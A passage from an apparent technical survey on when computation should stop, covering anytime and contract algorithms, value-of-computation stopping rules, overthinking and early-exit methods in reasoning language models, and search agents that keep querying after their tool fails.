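| 60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.0002 |

If the user has said that an expected quality of 0.8 is enough, the program should stop after about 16 seconds, whatever the price of computation. If the user hasn't said what quality is enough, cutting that price to a tenth would double the best running time from 23 to 46 seconds.

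A program can use the same curve to divide its time among several problems. Dean and Boddy showed that when returns diminish, the program should spend each moment on the problem where more thought gains the most. If two objects on the belt are due at the same time, and classifying the first correctly is worth twice as much, the robot should spend about seven seconds on the first and then divide the remaining time equally between the two.

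### Algorithms that need a deadline

Some algorithms produce better results with more time but need a time limit set in advance. Researchers call these contract algorithms, and those that can be stopped at any moment interruptible algorithms. A contract algorithm given 30 seconds may have no usable result if stopped after 20. This makes it a poor fit for a program that has to respond to outside events. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) gives the example of an automated trader that must decide whether to buy or sell the moment a price changes.

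A developer can make an interruptible algorithm by running a contract algorithm repeatedly with longer and longer time limits and returning the result of the longest finished run. The standard choice is to double the limit each time. Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, for example, finish 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds after the start. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends. If the interruption comes just before second 31, the longest finished run is the 8-second one, which has a quality of 0.55 on the curve above. A contract algorithm given all 31 seconds from the start would have reached 0.95.

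At worst, then, the program has used about four times as long as the run whose result it returns. Tripling the limits instead of doubling them raises this factor from 4 to 4.5, because the program can lose more time on an unfinished run. Raising them by only half each time also gives 4.5, because more time goes into short runs that later ones replace. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) cites an earlier proof that no schedule on one processor can do better than 4. It also gives the best schedule for any number of processors, which reduces the factor to 2.6 with two processors and 1.4 with ten. The factor rises if the program must be ready to answer more than one problem. For one processor that may have to answer either of two problems, it is 6.75 by the general formula that López-Ortiz and colleagues proved optimal.

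### The value of one more step

A performance profile gives the average gain from more time, but a program partway through a problem often has more specific information. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from one more step of thinking, minus the value of the time and other resources that step uses. Computation doesn't change the outside world, so it can help only by changing what the program does next. A chess program with only one legal move gains nothing by thinking about it, however unclear the position is.

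The exact value of a step also depends on the steps that could follow it. The definition that *Learning to select computations* (2017) takes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald assumes that the program continues in the best possible way after the step, and it also counts the time those later steps take. Calculating this would mean planning the whole course of thinking in advance. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, therefore valued each step as if it were the last. Under the resulting one-step rule, the program stops when the next step isn't expected to improve its decision enough to justify the time it takes. A program that used this assumption to play the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program that scored positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

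Russell and Wefald also showed that the assumption is false in general. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) gives conditions under which it is safe: working out the value of a step takes negligible time, each further step is expected to gain no more than the one before, and the penalty for each step is no smaller than for the one before. The curve above meets these conditions. The 23rd second gains 0.0105 and the 24th gains 0.0095, so the one-step rule correctly stops at 23 seconds. The rule goes wrong when a step gains little by itself but makes a later one valuable.

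*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which an agent must choose between two plans, and success has a utility of 1. Plan A works half the time. Plan B works either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent considers the two rates equally likely. It can simulate plan B, and in this version each simulation subtracts 0.005 from the agent's utility.

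1. At first, both plans have a 50% chance of success. If one simulation of B succeeds, B's chance rises to 5/9. If it fails, B's chance falls to 4/9 and the agent can choose A. The average gain is 1/2 × 1/18, or about 0.028, so the simulation is worth its cost.
2. Suppose it fails. The agent now prefers A. Another simulation could at best bring B back to 50%, level with A, so it cannot improve the decision. The one-step rule stops here.
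3. Two successes in a row would bring B to 5/9. They have a probability of 2/9, so the average gain is 2/9 × 1/18, or about 0.012. The agent pays for the second of these simulations only if the first succeeds, so the average cost is about 0.007. It should continue.

The same thing happens if the first simulation succeeds, because it would then take two failures to change the agent's mind. The one-step rule therefore always stops after one simulation, with a net value of 0.523. The best rule continues until successes and failures differ by two. It takes 3.6 simulations on average and has a net value of 0.532, so the one-step rule misses almost a third of what the agent could gain by thinking.

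Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule continues, the best rule continues too, so the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late. They also proved that the best rule's average number of steps cannot exceed the value of knowing the truth for certain divided by the penalty per step. In the example, that limit is 0.083/0.005, or about 17 simulations. A single run can exceed it, because each pair of simulations has a 4/9 chance of returning the agent to where it began. About one run in 660 takes 18 or more simulations, so its total penalty exceeds what the truth was worth at the outset. As in Weitzman's search, the penalty already incurred is no reason to stop.

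### Thinking about an option is different from trying it

Choosing what to think about resembles the "bandit problem" in statistics, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines with unknown odds to play. Every pull has a real payoff, so learning about a bad machine means losing money on it. Programs for the board game Go have often used bandit rules to decide which moves to simulate. Hay and colleagues argue that the theory doesn't fit, because simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. A program that follows bandit rules therefore spends too little time on moves that look poor but might turn out well. The rules also include no decision to stop, because they assume that the gambler plays forever.

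Choosing what to think about also differs from opening Weitzman's boxes. Weitzman's searcher can take a reward only from an open box, and one reservation value per box is enough to determine the order. An agent can adopt a plan without examining it, so the best order for examining plans may depend on which other plans are available. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, the first plan is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out the value of either reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the agent also has a plan known to be worth 0, it should examine the first plan first. If the known plan is worth 1, it should start with the second, because it can use the known plan if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25.

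Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of further simulations but assumes they will all examine the same option. On simulated choices among 25 options, it clearly did better than both the one-step rule and a bandit rule. For Go, they used a simpler estimate of a simulation's value. They modified the program Pachi to choose its first-level simulations by this estimate, to move once no simulation was worth more than a set threshold, and to save the unused simulations for later moves. The modified program won up to 64% of games on a small board against a version that used the bandit rule. Because it differed in both how it chose simulations and when it stopped, the result doesn't show how much stopping contributed.

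The experiment suggests how an agent with a fixed computing budget can weigh the benefit of another simulation against what it gives up. A simulation used on this move can't be used later, so the program gives up whatever that simulation would have gained on a later move. Hay and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate that gain accurately. They found a workable value by trial, playing 1,000 games at each setting.

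### Paying to check progress

An average curve can look unlike any individual run. Suppose a proof search has the same small chance of succeeding at every moment and takes 10 seconds on average. Each run has a quality of 0 until it finds the proof and 1 afterwards, so the average quality at time t is the chance that a run has succeeded by then. That chance is 1 − e^(−t/10), the same curve as in the earlier example.

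An agent that can't see whether the search has succeeded should again stop after 23 seconds. An agent that can check without penalty should search until the proof appears, which raises the net value from 0.67 to 0.90. If each check subtracts 0.02 from the net value, as much as two seconds of searching does, the result depends on how often the agent checks.

| When the agent checks | Net value |
|---|---|
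| Never (stops after 23 seconds) | 0.67 |
| Every second | 0.68 |
| Every 6 seconds | 0.82 |
| Every 20 seconds | 0.75 |
| Continuously, at no cost | 0.90 |

Checking every second is hardly better than never checking, because the checks use up nearly everything they save.

Hansen and Zilberstein's method finds the best schedule of checks for any anytime algorithm whose progress depends only on the current quality of its result. It needs a table of how likely each level of quality is to lead to each other level after a given time. The calculation starts at the last allowed moment and works backwards. For every combination of time and quality, it determines how much longer to run and whether to then check again or hand over the result unchecked. Because it accounts for all later decisions, it avoids the error of the one-step rule.

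The method assumes that the agent can measure the quality of its solution when it spends time checking, which is often the hardest part. A route planner can measure its current route but usually can't tell how long the shortest one would be. A route of 260 km is nearly perfect if the shortest is 250 km and very poor if the shortest is 100 km. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that a program can often calculate a limit on how far its solution is from the best one. If it can prove that no route is shorter than 240 km, then 260 km is at most 8.3% too long, and it can immediately give the route to a user who accepts up to 10%.

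### Thinking about when to stop thinking

All these calculations take time, so an agent that worked out the value of every step before taking it could spend longer on the calculations than on the problem. A satisficer faces the same regress when it tries to calculate its best aspiration level.

Deciding when to stop also takes computation, so computer scientists usually do that work in advance. Hansen and Zilberstein's calculation runs before the agent starts, and the agent then only uses a finished table to look up what to do at the current time and quality. Horvitz called this compiling the metareasoning (reasoning about how to reason). If building the table takes an hour and agents use it a million times, building it adds less than four thousandths of a second to each task.

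Building the table requires a model of how the algorithm progresses. Without one, an agent can learn a rule from experience. Hansen and Cohen (1992), in *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, showed that a form of reinforcement learning can find the same monitoring rule as the exact calculation. Hansen and Cohen (1993), in *Learning Monitoring Strategies to Compensate for Model Uncertainty*, extended the approach to agents that incur a penalty for observing their surroundings.

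Like an aspiration level, a rule of this kind doesn't need to be very accurate. In the first example, a program that stops after 20 seconds instead of 23 loses only 0.005, half the penalty for one second.

The larger danger is that a new problem may not resemble the ones used to make the rule. Suppose a developer compiles a rule for the proof search from problems that all have proofs. The rule will be to continue until a proof appears, since each second of search gains ten times as much as it loses. On a problem with no proof, the agent will never stop. If one problem in five has no proof, and checks take no time, the agent should give up after about 36 seconds, when the chance that a proof exists has fallen to 10%. A rule based only on current quality can't tell the agent when to give up, because the quality is 0 until a proof is found. The developer has to include the time spent without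 success in the rule, and to have seen enough problems without proofs to know how common they are.

Compiling a rule doesn't remove the regress entirely, because the developer still has to decide how much work to put into the rule. But the developer makes that decision once for many tasks, and can make it roughly.

### What a language model would need

A language model that writes out its reasoning uses computation on every token, so a harness could in principle apply this theory to it if the reasoning met three conditions.

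An anytime algorithm must have an answer available at any point. A reasoning trace that breaks off in the middle may contain no answer, so the harness needs a way to make the model give its best answer so far. A model that plans its reasoning around a token limit stated in advance is closer to a contract algorithm, and stopping it before that limit may leave nothing usable.

The quality of the answer must not fall as the reasoning continues, at least on average. The route planner meets this condition because it can measure each route and keep the shortest. A model with a reliable verifier can likewise keep its best answer. Without one, it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

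The third condition is a signal of progress that the harness can observe during the reasoning with little extra computation, and that predicts whether more reasoning will improve the answer. Dean and Boddy's definition doesn't include this condition, but an agent needs it to adapt its stopping time to the problem. Without this signal, the harness can only give every problem of the same type the same amount of time.

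## Overthinking and early exits in reasoning models

A language model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after this has stopped improving the answer or has started to make it worse. It underthinks when it answers, or drops a promising line of reasoning, when more work would have helped. A harness can limit overthinking with an early exit, which ends the reasoning trace before the model does when a signal suggests the answer is ready. If the signal is misleading, the early exit causes underthinking instead.

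### What more effort buys

In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that extra test-time compute helps more when it is allocated according to the difficulty of each problem. Late that year Xingyu Chen and colleagues described how reasoning models waste compute on easy problems such as 2 + 3. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the models' outputs on such problems were tens or even hundreds of times longer than those of ordinary models, with little gain in accuracy. By 2025 several groups had reported that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning traces get longer.

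Companies now let users choose a reasoning model's level of effort. *TuringSpace* (2026) varied this setting on 125 interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, gives the developers' own figures for two Chinese models.

| Model | Test | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | CAPTCHAs | 67.2% | 83.2% |
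| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | CAPTCHAs | 29.6% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | CAPTCHAs | 28.8% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | Developer's coding benchmark | 31.4% | 34.5% |

The DeepSeek model used about 2.5 times as many tokens at the higher setting. GLM-5.3 used about 75,000 tokens per task instead of 50,000 and scored three points higher. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained almost nothing on the CAPTCHAs, scoring between 29.6% and 33.6% at every level.

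More effort can also make performance worse. On the computer-use tasks in *CLASHarness* (2026), raising effort from low to high improved five of ten models and left four unchanged, but Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got stuck in repetitive reasoning and used up the 20 steps allowed per run.

The strongest models vary their effort more from task to task. In *TuringSpace*, GPT-6 Astra wrote 2.3 times as many thinking tokens on the hardest quarter of the tasks as on the easiest, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 1.8 times as many. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote nearly the same amount on both.

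These results compare whole runs. To see what happens inside a trace, researchers have to interrupt it, which usually requires a model they can run themselves. So nearly all the evidence on overthinking within a trace comes from open models, most of them small.

### Answers that flip from right to wrong

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tracked how answers change as a model reasons for longer. They used two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, and 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

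1. Set a token limit for the reasoning.
2. If the model tries to finish before the limit, append the word "Wait" so that it continues. At the limit, end the reasoning and take the model's answer.
3. Repeat this for 32 limits, from 500 to 16,000 tokens.
4. Compare the answers at neighbouring limits. A change from wrong to right is a positive flip, and a change from right to wrong is a negative flip.

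DeepSeek-R1-32B gained less and less from each extra token:

| Token limit | Accuracy | Change per extra 1,000 tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | – |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | +6.4 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | +4.4 |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | +1.9 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | +1.8 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | +0.5 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | −0.2 |

The paper also reports that negative flips outnumber positive ones from about 7,000 tokens, but its flip counts don't fit its accuracy figures. Each positive flip adds a correct answer and each negative flip removes one. There were 43 positive flips and 61 negative ones from 8,000 tokens on, so the model should have ended with fewer correct answers, but accuracy rose from 53.8% at 8,000 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000. The flip counts are therefore poor evidence that longer reasoning reduces accuracy, and the fall in accuracy after 12,000 tokens amounts to only about half a problem out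 of 60. The evidence for diminishing returns is much stronger.

The researchers also read 80 negative flips. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens, but then wrote that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198. The method may encourage this, since "Wait" prompts the model to reconsider an answer it was about to give.

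The best token limit depended on the problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy peaked at a limit of 10,000 tokens.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues then ended traces early when they saw warning signs: words such as "actually", changes in the intermediate answer, or falling confidence. This kept 97% of the peak accuracy with 60% of the compute. Stopping every trace at 8,000 tokens does nearly as well. According to the table, it keeps 96% of the peak accuracy with two thirds of the tokens used at the peak.

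### Does longer reasoning make answers worse?

Without a prescribed reasoning length, DeepSeek-R1-32B was right on 71.9% of traces under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% of those over 12,000. This doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the errors, because hard problems produce both longer traces and more mistakes.

The same effect can distort a curve that follows traces over time, as Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) show in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. Suppose four traces are running and three of them have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the traces still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

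They separated the two effects for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the harder MATH-500 problems. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 4.4 points. The traces that kept going improved by 20.0 points, but the departure of finished traces, which were mostly correct, took away 24.4. In all six models they tested, the traces that kept going improved on average. (The AIME table doesn't have this problem, because every trace ran up to every limit.)

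Reasoning models sometimes reach a correct answer and then abandon it. Zhou, Rong and Lin took 379 places in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B where the model had the right answer, and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and a few problems accounted for most of the loss. A rule that knew the correct answers and stopped each trace at the best place would raise accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for the 7B model. It would also save 39% of the tokens, so the main reason to stop early on these problems is to save tokens.

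Losses may be larger on other tasks. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces from six open models about every 256 tokens, sampled 16 answers at each cut, and looked for the earliest point with the highest accuracy.

| Benchmark | Thinking tokens after the best point | Accuracy lost by the end (points) |
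|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79% | 1.8 |
| AIME | 57% | 4.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 60% | 12.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61% | 17.0 |

The small loss on MATH-500 agrees with the result for a perfect stopping rule. Part of the 17-point loss on GPQA-Diamond may come from choosing the best stopping point after seeing the results. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 32 stopping points. With 16 answers sampled at each, the highest-scoring point will average about 75% by luck, which looks like a loss of 25 percentage points even though the model's true accuracy never changed. Researchers could remove this bias by using half of the answers to choose the stopping point and the other half to measure its accuracy.

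*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) also reports large gains from ideal stopping, on both text and visual problems. Models more often lost the correct answer because their logic drifted or they reinterpreted the image, and rarely because of bad arithmetic. Shorter traces didn't prevent the drift or reinterpretation.

### What a forced answer shows

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted reasoning traces after every sentence and made the model answer, to find out when its answer stopped changing. With the open model Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These figures ignore brief flips that soon reversed, and they combine very different tasks. The answer changed about 1% of the time when the model had to choose a tool, but about three quarters of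 the time on mathematics problems with numerical answers.

*First Try Matters* (2025) similarly found that what models write after their first candidate answer mostly confirms it. But a forced answer shows only what the model would answer if stopped, which may be a guess, so it doesn't establish that the model had already decided and was only explaining itself. For example, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a false correction at 90 points where the 1.5B model had the right answer. The model was right only 32% of the time when forced to answer straight afterwards, but 94% of the time when allowed to continue.

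Text that leaves the answer unchanged isn't necessarily wasted either. The value of checking an answer depends on how often such checks find errors, even if a particular check finds none. A stable answer can also be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Datta and colleagues found that 67% of the reasoning came after the last lasting change to the answer, yet only 5% of the answers were right.

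### Underthinking

A long trace can also contain underthinking. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which wrong answers took 225% more tokens than right ones and included 418% more switches between lines of thought. The models therefore wrote about 37% fewer tokens per switch when they were wrong. Hard problems may cause both the switching and the errors, so these figures don't prove that switching causes the errors.

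Better evidence comes from the approaches that models abandon. *SteadyThought* (2026) reports that models often find an approach early that could lead to the correct answer, then switch away from it many times. Discouraging every switch would also keep models on approaches that don't work.

The effort setting can also cause underthinking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 45 points lower on the CAPTCHAs at its lowest setting than at its highest. Early exits can be just as harmful. In one test in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026), a rule that stopped when successive answers agreed cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME problems from 69% to 29%. Stopping too early can therefore lose far more accuracy than the roughly two points that perfect stopping would gain on MATH-500.

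### Signals for an early exit

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) includes an example that shows why choosing a signal is difficult. The ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. How old will Allen be in ten years? The open model Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens and reached the correct answer, 109. Forced answers along the way were:

| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
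|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A harness could use any of these signals:

- **Stability.** The harness stops when successive forced answers agree. If it requires two in a row, it stops after 128 tokens and returns 99, which is Allen's age now. If it requires three, it stops after 1,024 tokens, when the model has almost finished anyway.
- **Confidence.** The harness calculates the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of its forced answer, and stops when this passes a threshold such as 0.95.
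- **Entropy.** This measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The formula is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.08. The harness stops when entropy is low or has settled.
- **Internal activations.** The harness stops when a probe, a small classifier like the one in *Thought calibration*, predicts that the answer won't change.

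Probes can work well if the harness doesn't use them to cut too much reasoning. Datta and colleagues used one with Qwen3-4B to save about 500 tokens per query, and accuracy fell by at most 2 points on multiple-choice and numerical questions. When they set it to save about 1,050 tokens on the numerical questions, accuracy fell by 19 points.

A model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy, especially after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and much less well afterwards. Hosseini and colleagues also found that confidence tends to rise late in a trace even when the answer is wrong, so a harness that waits long enough may measure high confidence whether or not the answer is right.

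*OS-Pruner* (2026) applies the value of computation to a reasoning trace. It trains a small add-on to continue only when the expected improvement in the answer is worth more than the extra tokens, rather than using a fixed confidence threshold.

### Two methods that need no retraining

REFRAIN, which Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present in *Stop When Enough*, looks for repetition. It ends the trace at a paragraph that meets three conditions:

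- An earlier paragraph has already proposed an answer.
- The paragraph contains a word or phrase that signals reconsideration.
- Its meaning is very close to that of an earlier paragraph.

The method adjusts its threshold for closeness in meaning as it works through a set of questions, favouring values that have recently produced short traces and confident answers. Across four benchmarks, it used 20–55% fewer tokens. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it saved 39% while accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.2%. With gpt-oss-20B, it saved 36% and accuracy rose from 80.8% to 84.2%. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.1%, but some of that gain may be chance, since it amounts to only 13 more correct answers out of 198.

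CoDE-Stop, the method of Hosseini and colleagues, tries to end hopeless traces as well as successful ones. In their tests, traces that led to wrong answers averaged more than 25,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for correct ones. Each time the model writes "Wait", the harness forces an answer and measures its confidence c. It stops if c reaches a threshold that starts at 0.90 and soon rises to 0.95. It also marks a step as unstable if

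2c − c′ < 0.55

where c′ is the confidence at the previous step. Confidence of 0.6 therefore counts as unstable if it has fallen from 0.7, but not if it has risen from 0.5. When the weighted total of unstable steps reaches a limit, the harness gives up and takes the current answer.

Across four models, the method cut reasoning tokens by 25–50%, averaged over four benchmarks. Including the tokens spent on forced answers, it cut total tokens by 19–43%. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.9%. Qwen3-14B had the largest token savings, but its average accuracy fell from 83.3% to 78.1%, and its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 65.2% to 54.2%. That setting would be unsuitable for science questions if the user can accept a loss of only a few points.

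Small details of how a harness interrupts the model may matter as much as the signal. Both groups tested an earlier confidence rule called DEER on MATH-500. Sun and colleagues found that it cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 91.4% to 51.2%, while Hosseini and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B by less than a point. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, since Qwen3-8B falls between the other two.

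### A learned rule or a fixed limit?

Early-exit studies usually compare their savings with letting the model finish. Dong and colleagues compared their learned rule with a fixed token limit for every question, which is harder to beat. Their rule forces the model to answer at up to 14 points in its reasoning and combines eight features, including confidence, stability and the number of tokens so far. With either method, the model could get at most 5% of all questions wrong by stopping early when full reasoning would have got them right. The researchers used questions with known answers to choose settings that met this requirement with 95% confidence.

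Neither method was always better. With Qwen3-32B, they saved these shares of the tokens:

| Benchmark | Fixed limit | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500 | 18.3% | 28.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 33.4% | 19.2% |

Across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the fixed limit saved 20.5% on average and the learned rule saved 22.7%. Rules based on a single signal did worse. When the researchers chose among four such rules, their choice saved less than the fixed limit in 13 of the 15 combinations.

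The fixed limit does well on MMLU-Pro because it shortens every long trace, including those on questions the model would get wrong anyway, where stopping early loses no correct answers. The learned rule's signals are less likely to trigger a stop on those questions. On GPQA-Diamond, some correct answers appear very late, so a fixed limit has to be long enough for those questions, but the learned rule can stop sooner on the others.

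Forced answers also add cost. A company that runs its own model can reuse the processing of the trace so far, but one that pays for access to another company's model may have to resend the trace for each forced answer. When resent text was priced at a quarter of the rate for new text, the learned rule with 14 checks saved nothing on GSM8K or MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-32B, while the fixed limit still saved about 25%.

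Savings on one task may not carry over to another. When Dong and colleagues applied settings chosen on one benchmark to another, each method exceeded the 5% tolerance in 18 of 44 cases. With Qwen3-8B settings chosen on GSM8K, the fixed limit lost 22.6% of the questions on MATH-500 and the learned rule lost 21.6%. Choosing the settings again with questions from the new task fixed this. That takes at least 59 questions with known answers, because a rule with a true loss rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of losing none of them.

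### Is a reasoning trace an anytime algorithm?

Reasoning traces meet only some of the conditions for an anytime algorithm. A harness can usually get an answer at any point by forcing one, which took only 4 to 11 tokens on average in tests by Dong and colleagues. Forcing an answer is less effective when the model does part of its reasoning after the trace. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote very short traces and then worked out the solution in its response. It scored 79% when it could write that response, but 66% when it had to answer immediately after the trace.

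In mathematics, answers don't seem to get worse on average as reasoning continues, apart from a small decline at the longest limits researchers have tested. This is less certain for science questions and programming.

The hardest condition to meet is that the harness can tell, with little extra computation, whether more reasoning will help. Zhou, Rong and Lin describe two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer if they continue. If the harness stops them now, the first has a 75% chance of being right and the second 25%. It should stop the first and continue the second, but a classifier that predicts only the final result would give both the same score. Confidence describes only the current answer, so it cannot show whether continuing would improve it. The harness needs both estimates for the same trace, and so far it can get useful ones only after calibration on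 similar tasks.

The text of a trace may also be a poor guide to the computation that produces the answer. Earlier studies cited by Datta and colleagues found that researchers could rewrite or shorten traces with little effect on accuracy. This is a particular concern for REFRAIN, which uses only a paragraph's wording to judge whether it is redundant. Forcing the model to answer early tests the effect of stopping more directly, but it requires a model that can be interrupted. If the provider hides the trace, a developer can usually only choose an effort setting before the work begins, which makes the model more like a contract algorithm than an anytime one.

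## Agents that keep searching after the search has failed

A search agent produces clearer evidence of its progress than a reasoning trace does, because it gets a result after every query and often writes down whether that result helped. To stop well, it must judge the latest result correctly, assess whether another search is worthwhile, and act on both judgements.

An agent can judge its situation correctly and still take the wrong action, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark on managing stock, isolates this gap by comparing each agent with an ideal reasoner that has the same information. The gap can make an agent do too little. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), the open model Qwen3-235B often judged correctly that it needed a tool but didn't call it, though it mostly did call the tool when it reasoned first. Many search agents do the opposite and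 keep calling a tool after judging that it has stopped helping.

### A search tool that returns the wrong pages

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents questions that require facts from two different documents. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts. The agent could search the paragraphs, look up a keyword or answer, and it had eight actions in all. When the researchers made the search fail, it returned a paragraph from another question's set. They used six patterns of failure:

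- The search always works.
- It never works.
- It fails once, twice or three times and then recovers (three patterns).
- It works twice and then fails for good.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the result was useful or useless. They then discarded the copy, so the question couldn't influence the run. The agents called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. (For one of the seven, Claude Sonnet 5, the team kept too few of these judgements to say.)

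When the search never worked, most of the agents kept searching. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions. Without intervention, it answered one of them, incorrectly. When the harness forced it to answer after the fifth useless result, it answered 114 correctly.

Mistaken beliefs about the value of another search explain only part of why the agents kept searching. The basic instructions made such beliefs somewhat more reasonable, because they mentioned neither the eight-action limit nor that a missing answer counted as wrong. To check for these beliefs, the researchers asked three of the smaller open models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Qwen3-8B did overestimate the benefit of continuing. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only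 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B did so at 267 of 2,443.

### What does an agent stop on?

An agent that stops because of useless results can get the same score as one that always stops at its sixth action. Zhang and colleagues tell them apart with the time-matched contrast, Δ. It compares histories at the same step, some in which the agent has judged every result useless and others in which the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful. Δ is the share of the first group in which the agent now answers, minus the same share of the second.

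Suppose four imaginary agents have each seen five results:

| Agent | Answers after five useless results | Answers after useless, useless, useful, useless, useless | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after five useless results in a row | 100% | 0% | +1.00 |
| Always answers at its sixth action | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Waits for its last action | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Answers mainly when it has found something | 10% | 40% | −0.30 |

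The comparison has to be at the same step because useless results accumulate over time. Simply comparing long runs of failure with short ones would make the agent that always answers at its sixth action seem to respond to the evidence. The published Δ averages over decisions after three to six results, so a simulated agent that followed the five-result rule scored +0.38 instead of +1.

All four open models had a negative Δ when left alone, from −0.11 to −0.02. A negative Δ isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent that has found something useful has a reason to answer. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of one more useless result while holding earlier useful evidence constant. For the three smaller models, the extra useless result lowered the chance of answering by 1 or 2 percentage points, when it should have raised that chance.

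### What instructions change

The researchers then changed the instructions. The table gives the average success of the four open models over the six failure patterns and the range of their Δ values.

| Condition | Average success | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 35% | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 36% | −0.32 to +0.01 |
| Permission, plus the eight-action limit and a countdown | 42% | −0.20 to 0.00 |
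| Permission, plus the five-result rule in words | 36% | −0.31 to +0.09 |
| Limit and countdown, plus a price per search | 42% | −0.19 to +0.09 |
| Harness enforces the five-result rule | 40% | +0.33 to +0.37 |
| Limit and countdown, plus the enforced rule | 44% | +0.19 to +0.27 |

Allowing models to answer from memory barely changed the behavior of two of the smaller models, but it made Qwen3-8B answer too soon. In tests where the search started working again after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

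Telling the models the limit raised success, but mostly by making the smaller models answer at the deadline. Doubling the limit to 16 actions moved these models' typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. On a source that never worked, they made about twice as many searches and got no more answers right. The larger Qwen3-32B's typical answer moved by only one step, but it still made 46% more searches with almost no gain.

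Each search deducted 0.05 points, and a correct answer earned 1 point. Two models partly followed the written rule, but none did as well as when the harness enforced it. The smaller models still didn't stop until the deadline. They didn't use a running count of useless results to decide when to stop, even when it was in the conversation, so losing count wasn't why they kept going.

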